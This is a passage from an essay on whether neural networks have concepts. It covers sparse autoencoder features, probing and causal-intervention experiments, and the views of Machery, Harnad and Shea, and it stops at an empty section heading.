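The essay also gives an example of how allowing an autoencoder more directions can make its description worse. A network might represent coloured shapes with three directions for colours and three for shapes. An autoencoder with enough directions could instead learn nine, one for each combination. The penalty can encourage this. If the directions for red and square are at right angles and each has strength 1, describing a red square with both gives a total strength of 2. A single direction for red squares could produce the same vector with a strength of √2, about 1.41, and so a lower penalty. The label "red square" would then fit the examples perfectly but hide that the network had combined a colour and a shape.

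Naming features from their strongest examples can go wrong in other ways. The essay reports features in small language models that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural in certain sentences. In their strongest examples from the whole dataset, many of these features appeared to have a more specific role. A label based only on those examples would have missed what the features did in the sentences under study.

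A network might also know something without having any feature for it. This idea comes from Dennett, who called such knowledge tacit. A chess player may look up the rule for how a knight moves, but a system could also produce only legal knight moves through many small processes, with no single state that stands for the rule. So neither finding an apple feature nor failing to find one would show whether a model has the concept of an apple.

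### Features in networks that have learned nothing

A 2025 study by Thomas Heap and colleagues makes it harder to rely on labels alone. They trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing from text, and found features that an automatic test rated about as interpretable as those from trained transformers. One likely reason is that even a random network gives the word "apple" a different vector from other words, and some trace of that vector survives in later layers. A feature that picks up the trace will be most active in passages about apples. "Apple" would fairly describe those passages, but the pattern comes from the text, not from anything the network has learned.

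In the same year, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that probes built from sparse autoencoder features were worse than ordinary probes at recognising harmful requests in unfamiliar data. One might expect the features to carry over to new cases at least as well if they were the categories the model itself uses. They could still be those categories, though, because the autoencoder may have lost useful information when it rewrote the vectors.

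Defenders can reply that the better evidence for features never came only from their strongest examples. Amplifying the bridge feature changed what a model wrote about. A network with random weights could not produce this result because it cannot write sensible text at all. It also would not give similar vectors to "small" and "petit", or to the name of a bridge and a photograph of it. These replies support features that have passed such tests more than the much larger number that have only a label.

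The essay's author, who also works on sparse autoencoders, offers a different defence, that the method can be useful even if the strong hypothesis is false, because researchers may only want to find some important things a model represents. A complete list matters to those who hope to show that a model contains nothing dangerous. The same distinction applies to concepts, since a single well-tested feature could show that a network represents apples, but a long list of features could not show that it represents nothing else.

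### Information, use and error

Freiesleben sets two conditions for saying that part of a network represents a concept. The part must be active when the network receives instances of the concept, and removing or altering it must remove or alter the concept's role in the network's predictions. Millière and Buckner give similar conditions, which they call the information condition and the use condition, and cite a 2023 paper by Harding on testing such claims in language models. They add that a representation must be capable of being wrong.

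They illustrate the tests with grammatical number. In "The key to the cabinets is missing", the verb must agree with "key", not the nearer noun, "cabinets". To find out whether a model represents the subject as singular, researchers first train a probe on the activation vectors for many sentences with subjects known to be singular or plural. If the probe also does well on new sentences, the vectors meet the information condition.

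Suppose the probe uses the direction (0.6, 0.8) in a two-unit layer and counts a positive strength as plural and a negative one as singular. The vector (1, 0.5) has a strength of 1 in this direction, so the probe classifies the subject as plural. To test whether the model uses this information, the researchers subtract (0.6, 0.8) from the vector, which leaves (0.4, −0.3), with a strength of 0. If the model used the information, it should now make more errors in verb agreement. Its verbs should otherwise still make sense, since the researchers meant to remove only grammatical number.

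To test for error, researchers need a case in which the model makes a mistake. Suppose it continues "The key to the cabinets" with "are". If the probe classifies the activation as singular, the model may have represented the subject correctly and made its mistake later. If the probe classifies it as plural, the activation itself may be wrong, and the researchers can then try correcting it. Subtracting the direction (0.6, 0.8) twice from the activation (1, 0.5) gives (−0.2, −1.1). This changes the strength to −1 and leaves the part at right angles to the direction unchanged. If the model now writes "is", that is good evidence that it had represented the key as plural and that this caused the wrong verb.

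The evidence depends on having a reason to call the activation wrong. Otherwise one could say that it correctly represented "singular, or plural in certain confusing sentences". Millière and Buckner again appeal to the function that training gives an internal state. Here that function would be to record whether the subject is singular, and the state fails at it when it does not match the subject.

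It is harder to explain how a language model could acquire the function of representing apples, because training rewards it for predicting text, not for being right about apples. Millière and Buckner report a proposal by Mollo and Millière that later training can supply such a function. After learning to predict text, many models are trained further on people's ratings of their answers. If people prefer true answers, this training could favour internal states that carry accurate information about the world. The proposal is plausible, but people also give high ratings to answers that merely sound right, so one would have to show that training favoured a particular state because the information it carried was accurate.

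A model that passed all three tests would represent grammatical number, but it might still use that representation only to choose verbs. To have the concept PLURAL, it would have to meet further requirements, such as being able to combine PLURAL with other concepts.

### Putting Fodor's conditions to the test

Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, examined some of those further requirements by turning most of Fodor's five conditions for concepts into tests that a network could fail. A test of grounding combined the requirements that concepts apply to things and that people share them. Two tests covered the requirement that concepts be constituents, checking whether a concept is the same in different combinations and whether it can be removed without damaging the others. Another test covered the requirement that concepts be causes. Lovering and Pavlick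 left out the requirement that many concepts be learned, because few people doubt that networks learn.

The pictures showed simple shapes that varied in arrangement (a horizontal line, a vertical line or a ring), type (rectangles, ovals or polygons) and outline (clean or fuzzy). This gives 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 combinations, each with a made-up name. A "dax", for instance, was a horizontal line of ovals with clean outlines. Each name had 1,000 training pictures.

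Lovering and Pavlick compared five networks. Three had already learned from other images, one from labelled photographs and two, of different designs, from captioned pictures. The other two started with random weights and learned only from the new pictures. For each network, a linear classifier assigned one of the 18 names to the final activation vector, and further linear probes predicted the arrangement, shape and outline.

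The grounding test checked whether the right visual properties determined the name. The researchers chose 1,000 sets of positions and sizes and drew all 18 combinations for each, so that matching pictures differed only in the properties that mattered. The networks were correct about 98 per cent of the time. In a separate test, 150 people found the task harder. Their most common answer was correct 63 per cent of the time, partly because clean and fuzzy outlines were hard to tell apart.

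The researchers then made colour a misleading clue. When 99 per cent of the training pictures for each name had a particular colour, the networks with earlier training were still right about 75 per cent of the time on pictures where colour no longer helped. Guessing would have been right 5.6 per cent of the time. Even when colour predicted the name perfectly during training, these networks chose the name by shape about half the time. Lovering and Pavlick point out that such mistakes do not rule out symbols, because a program with explicit symbols could also learn to rely too heavily on colour.

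To test whether "vertical" was the same concept in different combinations, they trained the probes on some of the 18 classes and tested them on the rest. A probe trained to recognise vertical arrangements of ovals, for example, had to recognise vertical arrangements of rectangles. Probes trained on only one class for each arrangement were around 75 per cent accurate on new classes, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. Training on 15 classes improved their accuracy. So the networks seem to represent "vertical" in much the same way in different contexts, but a probe needs varied examples to find what the contexts have in common.

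The modularity test removed one property from the activation vector and checked whether the others survived. For example, after the researchers removed arrangement, the probe for arrangement should have done no better than guessing, while the probes for shape and outline should have worked as before. For the remaining properties, they counted accuracy above 75 per cent as a success, a threshold they admitted was arbitrary. All five networks largely passed, but when the researchers used only one class for each value of a property, removing one property sometimes damaged the others.

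All five networks failed the causality test. Removing arrangement from the vector should have left the classifier unable to choose between names that differed only in arrangement, but it still identified the arrangement far better than chance. Repeating the removal did not help, because performance on the other properties then got worse too.

A probe may no longer detect a property that can still affect the network's answer. Suppose two units give (1, 1) for ovals and (−1, −1) for rectangles, and the probe reads only the first unit. Removing the first unit's direction leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1). The probe now gets 0 for both shapes and can't distinguish them, but a classifier that also reads the second unit still can.

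Lovering and Pavlick likewise conclude that the classifier for names used different parts of the vector than the probes did. They suggest that the networks might represent "oval" and "horizontal" separately but also have a single representation of the combination, and that the name depends on this combined representation. If earlier layers built it from the separate representations, those could still have had a causal role there.

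They looked for signs of this by training probes and name classifiers at each layer. If the probes were right about arrangement, shape and outline 90, 80 and 90 per cent of the time, and their mistakes were independent, the name should be right about 65 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9). Accuracy mostly followed this pattern, and the names became recognisable only after the parts did. But in most networks, the probes and name classifiers made mistakes on different pictures until the final layer. When a probe classified an oval as a rectangle, the name classifier did not reliably make the corresponding mistake. This result is inconclusive too, because both outputs may have been guesses when the picture was unclear.

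The failure on causality may be due as much to the tools as to the networks. Lovering and Pavlick could remove only information that a linear classifier can read, and they reported the effect of removing a single direction. They also treated most of each network as one block, and they measured the answers of a classifier they had trained on the network's activations. Two classifiers trained on the same vectors relied on different directions, but this does not show what the network itself would use to produce an answer.

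The successes also have limits. The names depended on whether certain properties occurred together, so the order of the properties never mattered, whereas word order changes the meaning of "John loves Mary". The researchers consider passing their tests necessary but not sufficient for having Fodor's kind of concept. In three of the four tests, they kept the picture fixed and examined the internal state, which they offer as a first step towards testing whether a concept can be separated from perception. But a picture was always present, so nothing in the experiment resembled thinking about an oval without seeing one.

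### What later experiments changed

Later studies of language models measured how internal changes affected the model's output. Millière and Buckner cite a 2022 study in which erasing information about grammatical number directly impaired a model's ability to make verbs agree. Researchers have since traced parts of the mechanisms for agreement and for sentences such as "What did she buy?", in which "what" is the object of a later verb. In the experiments on binding and tensor products, researchers changed one part of a representation and predicted the model's new answer. This is stronger evidence than the effect of erasing information, because damage can make a model fail for many reasons.

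These results show that some networks meet the causal condition that all five of the earlier networks failed. They do not reverse the earlier result, since they concern different networks and tasks. Repeating the test with the same pictures and better tools would be more informative. Lovering and Pavlick pointed to newer methods that could alter information in ways a linear method cannot. If the networks still failed with these tools, the failure would be harder to attribute to the method.

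### Interaction concepts

Another approach defines a concept so that every network's output breaks down into concepts exactly. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, examine whether these "interaction concepts" deserve their name. Their example is the sentence "He is a green hand", in which "green hand" means a beginner. The two words together may affect a network's output in a way that neither does alone. One measures this by masking words and recording the output *v*:

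*I*(green, hand) = *v*(both) − *v*(green only) − *v*(hand only) + *v*(neither)

If the output is 1 for both words, 0.1 for "green" alone, 0.2 for "hand" alone and 0 for neither, the interaction is 0.7. The interaction and the two separate effects add up to 1, the output for both words. For larger sets of inputs, the formula adds and subtracts the outputs for every subset in the same way.

The parts add up to the output whatever the network does. Suppose the four outputs were 2, 5, 1 and 3, in the same order. The starting value is 3, the effects of the single words are 2 and −2, and the interaction is −1. These add up to 2, the first output. Because the sum would be right for any network, it is no evidence that this one has learned concepts. Li and Zhang recognise this and ask whether the measure might be only "a mathematical transformation".

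They propose four checks that a meaningful concept should pass. Only a few interactions should matter for each input, the same ones should recur across inputs and across networks, and each should consistently favour or oppose a given class. They tested networks trained on tabular data, images and three-dimensional models of objects. Typically 20 to 80 interactions had a noticeable effect on an input, and a list of 30 to 100 covered more than 60 to 80 per cent of the important interactions for a class. Between 50 and 95 per cent of one network's important interactions also appeared in another network trained for the same task, whereas the overlap for random sets of interactions was usually below 5 per cent. The strongest interactions were more likely to appear in both networks.

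The average consistency score was usually above 0.8. The lowest possible score is 0.5, which an interaction would get if it favoured a class half the time and opposed it half the time, so 0.8 is less impressive than it may sound.

Li and Zhang also found conditions in which networks did not learn such concepts. When they gave some training examples the wrong labels or added noise to the inputs, fewer interactions recurred and their effects became less consistent. In another experiment, they made all the birds blue and all the backgrounds red, so that colour alone could tell them apart. The networks then relied much less on combinations of image regions. The effects still added up to the output in each case, as the formula guarantees, but the checks can fail, so the researchers did not make these concepts true entirely by definition.

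The results still depend partly on choices people made. For the three-dimensional models, the researchers used eight to ten parts as inputs instead of 2,500 separate points. The dataset had already labelled these parts, such as a motorbike's light, front wheel and frame. An interaction between them may look like a human concept partly because people had already divided the motorbike into named parts.

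The measure also uses only the network's inputs and outputs, so it does not identify any activation. It can show that a network responds to a combination without showing that anything inside the network represents it. A table that listed the network's output for every masked input would have the same interactions.

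## Replacing concepts with category detectors and names

A test for whether an activation is a concept is useful only if the word "concept" names one sort of thing. Harnad and the philosopher Edouard Machery both argue that scientists should stop using the word, Machery because it names several sorts of thing and Harnad because it only marks a gap in our knowledge.

### Three things under one name

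*Précis of Doing without Concepts*, Machery's summary of his 2009 book, starts from how psychologists use the word "concept". For them, a concept of dogs is the information about dogs that a person retrieves from memory by default, whether she is identifying a dog, drawing a conclusion about dogs or reading a sentence about one. She retrieves other knowledge about dogs only when she needs it. For example, most people agree that a cheetah can outrun a man without first considering newborn cheetahs or old ones with arthritis.

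Psychologists disagree about what this information consists of. It might be a prototype, which is a statistical summary of what dogs are usually like; a set of exemplars, which are memories of particular dogs such as Fido and Rover; or a theory, which contains knowledge about causes and functions. Each proposal explains some experiments better than the others do. When people guess whether something true of one category is also true of another, they often rely on how similar or typical the categories are, which fits the prototype and exemplar proposals. But in a 2000 study, experts on trees often reasoned about causes instead.

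Psychologists have usually treated such results as evidence for one proposal over the others. Machery concludes that for most categories people have a prototype, a set of exemplars and a theory, and that these are separate concepts.

Machery rejects the reply that they are parts of a single concept, because the parts of one concept should not lead to conflicting judgements that a person regards as equally good. Someone may believe both that grandmothers have grey hair and that they are mothers of parents, but if a grandmother looks young, the person relies on the second belief. With tomatoes, neither judgement seems to take priority. In a study by Machery and Seppälä, many people accepted both "In a sense, tomatoes are a fruit" and "In a sense, tomatoes are not a fruit". For sentence pairs of this kind, between 20 and 80 per cent of people accepted both. Machery suggests that they consult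 a theory for one sentence and a prototype for the other. He allows that there are other explanations, and an obvious one is that the phrase "in a sense" prompts people to look for a second sense.

If Machery is right, concepts are not a natural kind. A natural kind is a class whose members share many scientifically important properties because of some common cause, as samples of water do because they consist of the same molecules. Prototypes, exemplars and theories are all stored in long-term memory and used in thinking, but Machery points out that psychologists use these properties to decide what to call a concept, so they did not discover that concepts share them.

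Machery argues on practical grounds for dropping the term "concept", without claiming that there are no concepts. He thinks scientists should drop a term that fails to pick out a natural kind unless keeping it has clear benefits, and that "concept" does harm by leading psychologists to look for one theory of things that have little in common. They could say "prototype", "exemplar" or "theory" instead, and "bodies of knowledge used in higher cognition" when they need a general term.

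He applies this only to psychology. He says philosophers usually use "a concept of dogs" to mean whatever enables someone to have beliefs and desires about dogs. Much of the dispute about neural networks concerns this sense. So even if psychologists gave up the word, the question of whether a network can have a thought about dogs would remain open.

### A name for an unknown mechanism

Harnad has banned the word "concept" from his laboratory, and anyone who says it must immediately say what they mean instead. He reports that they always mean the unknown mechanism in the brain that produces some ability, usually the ability to categorise something. If so, saying that a child recognises birds because she has the concept BIRD names whatever enables her to recognise them without explaining it.

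He also bans the word "representation", because it suggests that someone inside the head is looking at a copy of the world. He thinks that when people compare two shapes by mentally rotating one, the brain performs an operation on its input that leads to the right answer, and the rotated shape need not represent anything to anyone.

Harnad also doubts that Machery's three substitutes will explain much. People recognise penguins and ostriches as birds as reliably as they recognise robins, and he thinks no machine that matched birds to stored prototypes or examples could come close to human performance. A learner first needs a bird detector. In 2010 he thought nobody knew how brains learn such detectors. Trained image networks have since provided a working example of such learning, although people share only some of the networks' invariances.

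Harnad (2010), in *Eliminating the “concept” concept*, builds the rest of his account on detectors:

1. An animal learns by trial and error what to do with different kinds of thing, such as what to eat, what to avoid and what to sit on. The consequences of its mistakes tune its detectors. Evolution has tuned some others in advance.
2. Humans give arbitrary names to many of the categories they can detect.
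3. They combine the names into propositions, which can be true or false.
4. A proposition can define a new category for someone who has never met a member of it.

Many animals can do the first of these, but Harnad believes that only humans do the rest. Definitions spare people much trial and error, because one person can learn from experience which berries are poisonous and describe them to everyone else.

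Harnad (1992), in *Connecting Object to Symbol in Modeling Cognition*, applies his zebra example to a robot. Suppose its horse and stripe detectors each output a number between 0 and 1, and someone tells it "zebra = horse & stripes". The robot stores this string and then applies the name "zebra" whenever both outputs are above 0.5. A plain horse might produce 0.9 for horse and 0.1 for stripes, and a striped deckchair might produce 0.1 and 0.9, so the robot calls neither a zebra. The first zebra it meets might produce 0.8 and 0.9, so the robot names it correctly.

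A horse with painted stripes would also pass as a zebra. Harnad accepts this because he regards all such categories as provisional. The robot would revise its definition once painted horses caused it trouble. He requires only that some names connect directly to detectors, and "horse" need not be one of them.

### Why Harnad wants both a network and symbols

Harnad's symbol grounding problem is to explain how a system's symbols could have meaning for the system itself, and not just for the people who interpret them. The robot's detectors supply the grounding that a learner with only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary lacks.

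Harnad defines a symbol system as one that follows explicit rules, themselves made of symbols, by responding only to the symbols' shapes. It must also be possible to interpret the whole system consistently, not just one part of it. A payroll program meets this definition, since all its steps make sense as calculations about wages, but only its users know that it is about wages. Some critics thought the problem was that such symbols might have several interpretations. In *Symbol Grounding is an Empirical Problem*, Harnad (1993) replies that the symbols would be ungrounded even if only one interpretation fitted, because that interpretation would still come from outside the system.

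He supports this with a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, who imagines following a computer program's rules by hand to answer messages in Chinese, so well that the replies seem to come from a native speaker. Searle would still not understand Chinese, so running the program cannot be enough for understanding. Harnad accepts the argument but says it works only because Searle could carry out every step of the program himself. Searle could not do the same for a robot's camera, because no set of rules for handling symbols can replace responding to light. The argument therefore leaves open whether a robot could understand.

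Defenders of symbol systems wanted to solve this more simply, by attaching cameras and other sensors to a finished symbol system. Harnad thinks this badly underestimates how much work it takes to find out which things a symbol applies to. If every word in the Chinese dictionary were already connected to the right things, a learner would hardly need the definitions.

A network that has learned to name what it sees has such connections, but Harnad calls its names "an inert taxonomy" because it can't combine them into propositions. So his own model has three components: copies of the sensory input that preserve its shape, networks that find the invariants in them, and symbols that name the categories. In this model, a thought involves activity in all three. He therefore concluded in 1993 that "there are no concepts at the level of neural net activity alone", and that researchers should not assume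 concepts by fiat. At that time he still used "concept" for something that required all three components. By 2010 he thought that scientists who had found the mechanisms could call them whatever they liked.

The binding experiments weaken one part of this argument. They suggest that a network can learn parts that recombine, so the symbols may not need a separate component. But a language model trained only on text lacks the connection to sensory input that Harnad expected networks to provide. All its inputs are symbols, and Harnad argued in 1993 that activity that correlates with symbols does not ground them, since it only connects symbols with more symbols. Models that also take photographs as input are more plausibly grounded. They do not learn by acting on things and experiencing the consequences, as Harnad's animals do, but neither did the networks in his own simulations.

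### Learning a category from its description

In *From Robotic Toil to Symbolic Theft*, Cangelosi, Greco and Harnad tested whether a network could learn a new name from other names and then apply it to pictures. In their terms, "toil" means learning a category by trial and error, and "theft" means learning it from a description, which saves the learner that work.

The study trained ten small networks that differed only in their random starting weights. The 256 pictures showed circles, ellipses, squares and rectangles, each in eight sizes and eight positions. Each network received a picture through a "retina" of 49 units and had six more input units for names. Both groups of input units fed into five hidden units, which fed into 49 output units for a picture and six for names.

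Training had three stages. The networks first learned to respond to each picture by producing the largest example of the same shape, which took 10,000 passes through the pictures. Over the next 2,000 passes they learned to produce the shape's name as well. They also practised repeating a name, which allowed the name inputs to affect the hidden units. In the last stage they received only pairs of names, such as "circle" with "symmetric" or "ellipse" with "asymmetric", and learned to reproduce both.

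In the test that followed, the networks received only pictures. If a picture of a circle and the name "circle" had come to produce similar activity in the hidden units, the picture should also produce the name "symmetric", although the networks had never received that picture and that name together.

In a second experiment, the networks learned to name pictures of horses, turtles, stripes and spots. They then learned "zebra" from the names "horse" and "stripes", and "sportoise" from "turtle" and "spots". The test used pictures of a striped horse and a spotted turtle. In both experiments, a control group skipped the picture-naming stage.

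| | Networks that had learned the basic names | Control networks |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the test on "symmetric" and "asymmetric" | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Correct answers on "symmetric" and "asymmetric" | 92% | 63% |
| Passed the test on "zebra" and "sportoise" | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

A network passed if it was right at least half the time on every type of picture. Cangelosi and colleagues conclude that grounding transferred from the basic names to the new ones.

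The control group scored 63 per cent, but five of its networks got every circle and square right and every ellipse and rectangle wrong, as they would if they called everything symmetric. The three that passed may have had an advantage, because even before learning any names, the networks had placed circles closer to squares, and ellipses closer to rectangles, than they placed symmetric shapes to asymmetric ones. Cangelosi and colleagues suggest that these networks already had the category and lacked only its name.

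The statistics exaggerate the strength of the first result. Cangelosi and colleagues treated the 2,560 answers in each group as independent and found a difference far too large to be due to chance. But each network usually gave the same answer to all 64 pictures of a shape, so the effective sample was only ten networks per group. With samples that small, a gap as large as eight networks against three would arise by chance about 7 per cent of the time.

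The zebra result is clearer, though not as clear as the paper's text suggests. According to the text, the control networks were right 7 per cent of the time, but their listed results average about 36 per cent. Six of the ten control networks named most of the zebras correctly and failed only on the sportoises. The results also do not show whether a successful network would have called a plain horse a zebra, which matters because "horse & stripes" should exclude plain horses.

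No network learned "symmetric" or "zebra" by trial and error from pictures, so the experiments did not compare that kind of learning (toil) with learning from names (theft). They showed that a network can learn a name from other names and then apply it to pictures, if it can already apply the other names to pictures. The training also only loosely resembled a description, because the networks received several names at once, without a word for "is" or "and", and needed 1,000 rounds of correction to connect the names of the shapes with "symmetric" and "asymmetric". By the standard Harnad applied to the bare response "horse", these networks learned only associations between grounded names, which are a step towards propositions.

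### Defences of the word

Several psychologists and philosophers defended the word "concept" in commentaries published with Machery's summary in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*. Hampton (2010), in *Concept talk cannot be avoided*, compares it with "species" and "planet", which biologists and astronomers find hard to define but would struggle to do without. He argues that a prototype, a set of exemplars and a theory can all refer to dogs because they represent the same concept. They also work together. A child may first get to know a few dogs, then form a prototype from them, and later learn that dogs are mammals. Psychologists who study this process need a word for what the child comes to know more about.

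Machery answers that reference doesn't require a fourth concept. If a causal theory of reference like Fodor's is correct, the prototype of dogs and the theory of dogs can each refer to dogs by having the right causal connection with them. This answers Hampton's point about reference better than his point about development, since psychologists still have to explain how one body of knowledge grows out of another.

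David Danks offers a mathematical defence of the view that concepts are a single kind. He uses graphical models, which are diagrams of how features depend on one another, with numbers for the strength of each connection. Danks proved that these models can reproduce how people would categorise using prototypes, exemplars or theories, so the three may be special cases of one kind. But the same mathematics can describe processes with very different causes, so the proof does not establish that the three share a kind, though they may.

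The philosopher Daniel Weiskopf's defence is the most relevant to networks. He points out that vision may use prototypes too, so the word "prototype" covers both those that only help a person see and those that can combine freely with other ideas and apply to things nobody can perceive. He wants to reserve "concept" for the second kind. Machery calls this arbitrary. If some of a person's prototypes were useful for categorising and reasoning in the usual way but could combine with only a limited number of others, Weiskopf would have to say that they were not concepts, despite their similarity to the rest.

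This is a fair objection to drawing a sharp line, but the ability to combine could come in degrees. Giving up the word "concept" also would not remove the difference that Weiskopf describes. Someone who found a dog detector in a network would still want to know whether it could take part in a variety of thoughts.

Machery also rejects Harnad's alternative. He agrees that recognition requires sensorimotor processes but doubts that they can explain most thinking. Adding words does not help, he says, because people have to connect words with knowledge in long-term memory to understand them. In the zebra example, the string "horse & stripes" lets the robot pick out a zebra but not work out whether zebras need water. Harnad could reply that the robot can learn this from further propositions. But it would then have a store of information about zebras to consult whenever it reasoned about them,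 which is close to what Machery says psychologists mean by a concept.

### What a bird detector detects

Calling something a "bird detector" already specifies what it detects, so Harnad may have put back the content he wanted to remove. McDermott's warning about wishful names also applies here.

Harnad maintains that detectors have no meaning of their own. He thinks "bird" only describes what an animal or machine can sort from other things. But a detector can make mistakes, so there must be a standard of correctness. In a reply to the cognitive scientists Morten Christiansen and Nick Chater, he describes a world that contains only edible mushrooms and mildly poisonous toadstools that look much like them. People who eat a toadstool get sick, and people who refuse a mushroom go hungry. They learn from these consequences that they have made a mistake, and their detectors are corrected without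 anyone having to know what mushrooms and toadstools really are.

The example explains how a detector can go wrong, but the consequences would be the same whether it detected toadstools or anything that causes sickness. Harnad can accept this ambiguity in detectors because he does not give them content. It is harder to accept in names, because definitions that use them inherit it. If nothing determines whether "toadstool" means a type of fungus or anything poisonous, nothing determines whether a poisonous purple berry is a "purple toadstool". Harnad would expect people to adjust their use of the word when they came across such berries. They may well do so, but that would not settle what they meant by the word before.

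### Abstract and logical words

A detector for horses is easier to imagine than one for goodness, because good people, good knives and good arguments do not look or sound alike. Ludwig Wittgenstein similarly thought that games had no property in common. Philosophers have long used such examples to argue against the idea that all thought derives from sense experience.

Harnad replies that people can tell many games from non-games, and largely agree about them, so something must explain their success. Either detectors pick out games directly, or "game" depends on other names that depend on detectors. He does not think it matters that nobody can say what games have in common, because introspection rarely reveals how we recognise anything. What games share could also be complicated, such as a relation between things, the absence of something, or a set of alternatives.

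Allowing alternatives makes this claim very easy to satisfy, because a list of any collection's members would count as an invariant. The claim is informative only if the detector also works for new games that are not on the list. Harnad also assumes that a word's meaning must ultimately come from detectors. Defenders of conceptual role would say that much of the meaning of "good" comes from its connections with words like "ought" and "prefer".

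Unobservable things are less of a problem for Harnad, because propositions can describe them. He invents the "peekaboo unicorn", a horse with a horn that vanishes without a trace whenever anyone tries to observe it. No detector could respond to one, but someone who understands the words in the description knows what it would be.

The "&" in "horse & stripes" still needs to be explained. Harnad thinks that people could in principle learn words such as "and", "or", "some" and "all" from examples, but that a learner seems to need them already to notice and express combinations of features. He concludes that they are probably innate. The argument is stronger for expressing combinations than for noticing them. A unit can detect that two features are both present without having a symbol for "and" if it adds two inputs, each 0 or 1, and responds only when the total is above 1.5. But to use "and"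 in a definition, a system must be able to apply it to any two names. If this ability is innate, Harnad has accepted an important part of the language of thought.

### Concepts as awareness

A different objection is that detectors and names leave out the thinker's awareness. In *Reply to Stevan Harnad*, a post on a PhilPapers forum, Dennis Polis gives the example of a setting sun that activates the same pattern in someone's brain as an orange does. The sun makes the person think of oranges, but he can still judge that it is not an orange, so the activation alone does not determine his judgment. Polis holds that a concept is an awareness of some content, and that all knowing requires a subject who is aware of something.

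In the exchange, Harnad says that knowing what an apple is means being able to recognise, handle and describe apples. He calls awareness a feeling and wants to set it aside until science has explained what people can do. Polis replies that being aware of a knot in one's stomach is different from the knot, and that one can be aware of Pythagoras' theorem without any particular feeling. He adds that most people would not be convinced that a machine knew what an apple was because it output "apple" when shown one, and that abstract mathematics has no objects to handle.

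The sunset example shows that having something come to mind is different from judging that it is there. But a person who judges that the sun is not an orange is thinking about oranges, so the activation could be the concept ORANGE being used in that judgement. The example also does not show that correcting a classification requires awareness, because a robot could reject its first classification after checking that the object was in the sky and far too large.

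Polis's remark about the machine is stronger because it does not depend on any particular mistake. Searle's published thought experiment gives it related support by describing a system that gives all the right answers without understanding them. But the thought experiment concerns programs that only manipulate symbols, and it does not show that understanding is a kind of awareness. Polis's view would imply that someone who solves a problem without being aware of thinking about it uses no concepts.

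Harnad concedes part of this objection. He never claimed that grounding was the same as meaning, and he admits that a robot could do everything a person can do and still lack awareness, so that its symbols would mean nothing to it. He is only betting that this would not happen. He and Polis disagree mainly about whether a science of the mind can postpone the question of awareness. If Polis is right that it can't, researchers could identify every detector and binding mechanism in a network and still not know whether it had any concepts. They would also need a way to tell whether the network was aware of anything.

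## Concepts as labels in working memory

Someone planning a garden in winter can think about lavender, combine that thought with others and draw on memories of how the plant looks and smells. Fodor would identify the concept LAVENDER with the symbol that combines, while the psychologists Machery describes would identify it with the stored information. Shea (2024) argues in *Concepts at the Interface* that people need both but that the two are separate. He uses "concept" for the item that combines, which he describes as a temporary label in working memory. The label also gives access to the stored information.

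Working memory keeps a few items active while a person uses them, for example to add two prices in her head. Shea's theory is about deliberate thinking, which is usually conscious, but he mentions consciousness only to identify the kind of thinking he means. He can therefore leave aside the question about awareness that Harnad and Polis disagreed on.

### Whether to plant lavender

In *Distinctively Human*, a commentary on Shea's book, the philosopher Sarah Fisher uses lavender to illustrate the two sides of a concept. From the premise that lavender is a purple plant, a person can infer that some plants are purple without picturing anything. They could make the same inference about a plant they had never seen.

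By contrast, when the person in Fisher's example considers planting lavender by the front door, she pictures how it would look there, imagines bees humming as she leaves the house each morning, and recalls that lavender grows well in south-facing places. She decides to plant it.

On Shea's account, the labels for lavender, planting and the front door first combine into a thought. Each label then calls up what the person has stored. For lavender, this might include its colour, its scent, the movements of picking it, a feeling of nostalgia and facts about soil. Her perceptual and motor systems use this material to build a scene, a process Shea calls simulation, although no lavender is present. The results come together in what he calls a cognitive playground, where she can weigh the pleasant bees against, say, the width of the path.

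Simulating a situation can lead someone to conclusions they had not already stored. In Shea's example, someone imagines loading a chair into a car and finds that it would fit, then realises that it would leave no room for the children. Simulation can also succeed where reasoning fails. Shea's 2022 paper describes experiments in which people had to predict how far a glass could tip before water spilled out. Those who reasoned about it usually got it wrong, while those who imagined tipping the glass got it right.

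### What the label adds to a detector

A lavender detector that responds to an empty flower bed can only be giving a false alarm, but some detectors can work without their usual input. Each place cell in a rat's hippocampus responds when the rat is at a particular location, and cells for neighbouring locations become linked. When the rat plans a route, the cells temporarily stop responding to where it is, and its brain uses the links between them to compare possible paths. Shea took his idea of a "plug and play" representation from this case. But the map these cells form can represent only spatial relations. It could not represent that one place has a higher rent than another, whereas a person's label for a place can combine with the concept RENT, or with nearly any other concept.

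Shea's account still relies heavily on processes like those in a neural network. One such process takes a person from the shape and texture of a bird to the label BIRD. Another selects a different shade for GREEN LEAF than for GREEN SEA. People also seem to weigh many considerations at once when making a choice, and Shea thinks artificial networks often model this well.

His example of birds' bills shows what the label contributes. Someone may have learned to recognise birds partly by their bills without ever having thought that birds have bills. By noticing which real and imaginary animals she would call birds, she can form that thought and remember it. If she later learns that the Gentoo penguin is a bird, she can infer that it has a bill. Her detector already contained the information about bills but could use it only to classify what she saw.

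Brain damage provides some evidence that labels and stored information are separate. People with semantic dementia, which is associated with damage to the front of both temporal lobes, lose stored information. When shown a cup, they may be unable to name it or say what to do with it. People with semantic aphasia, which is associated with damage to other areas, including the left prefrontal cortex, often fail similar tests but have kept much of their knowledge, since they do better when given cues or simpler tasks. This pattern fits Shea's theory, but it mainly supports a distinction between storing knowledge and controlling its use, which a theory could accept without including labels.

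Experiments on learning new categories suggest a similar division. People sometimes look for a rule, such as "long neck and no spots", and a second task that occupies working memory then makes learning harder. They can also learn automatically from many features at once, with little interference from a second task. Automatic learning requires prompt feedback. It also suffers if the experimenter moves the response key, so what people learn this way seems partly tied to a particular response, as the frog's fly detector is tied to its tongue.

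A simulation also has to reflect how the labels combine. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contain the same three labels, but people imagine different scenes, with a different-looking dog in each. Shea points out that tensor products keep the dog's vector recoverable whatever role the dog plays, which explains what the two thoughts share but not why the biting dog looks different from the bitten one. He tentatively suggests that the space of possible dogs has a dimension for whether the dog acts or is acted on. The label's role in the thought would then select part of that space.

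### What ties a label to its information

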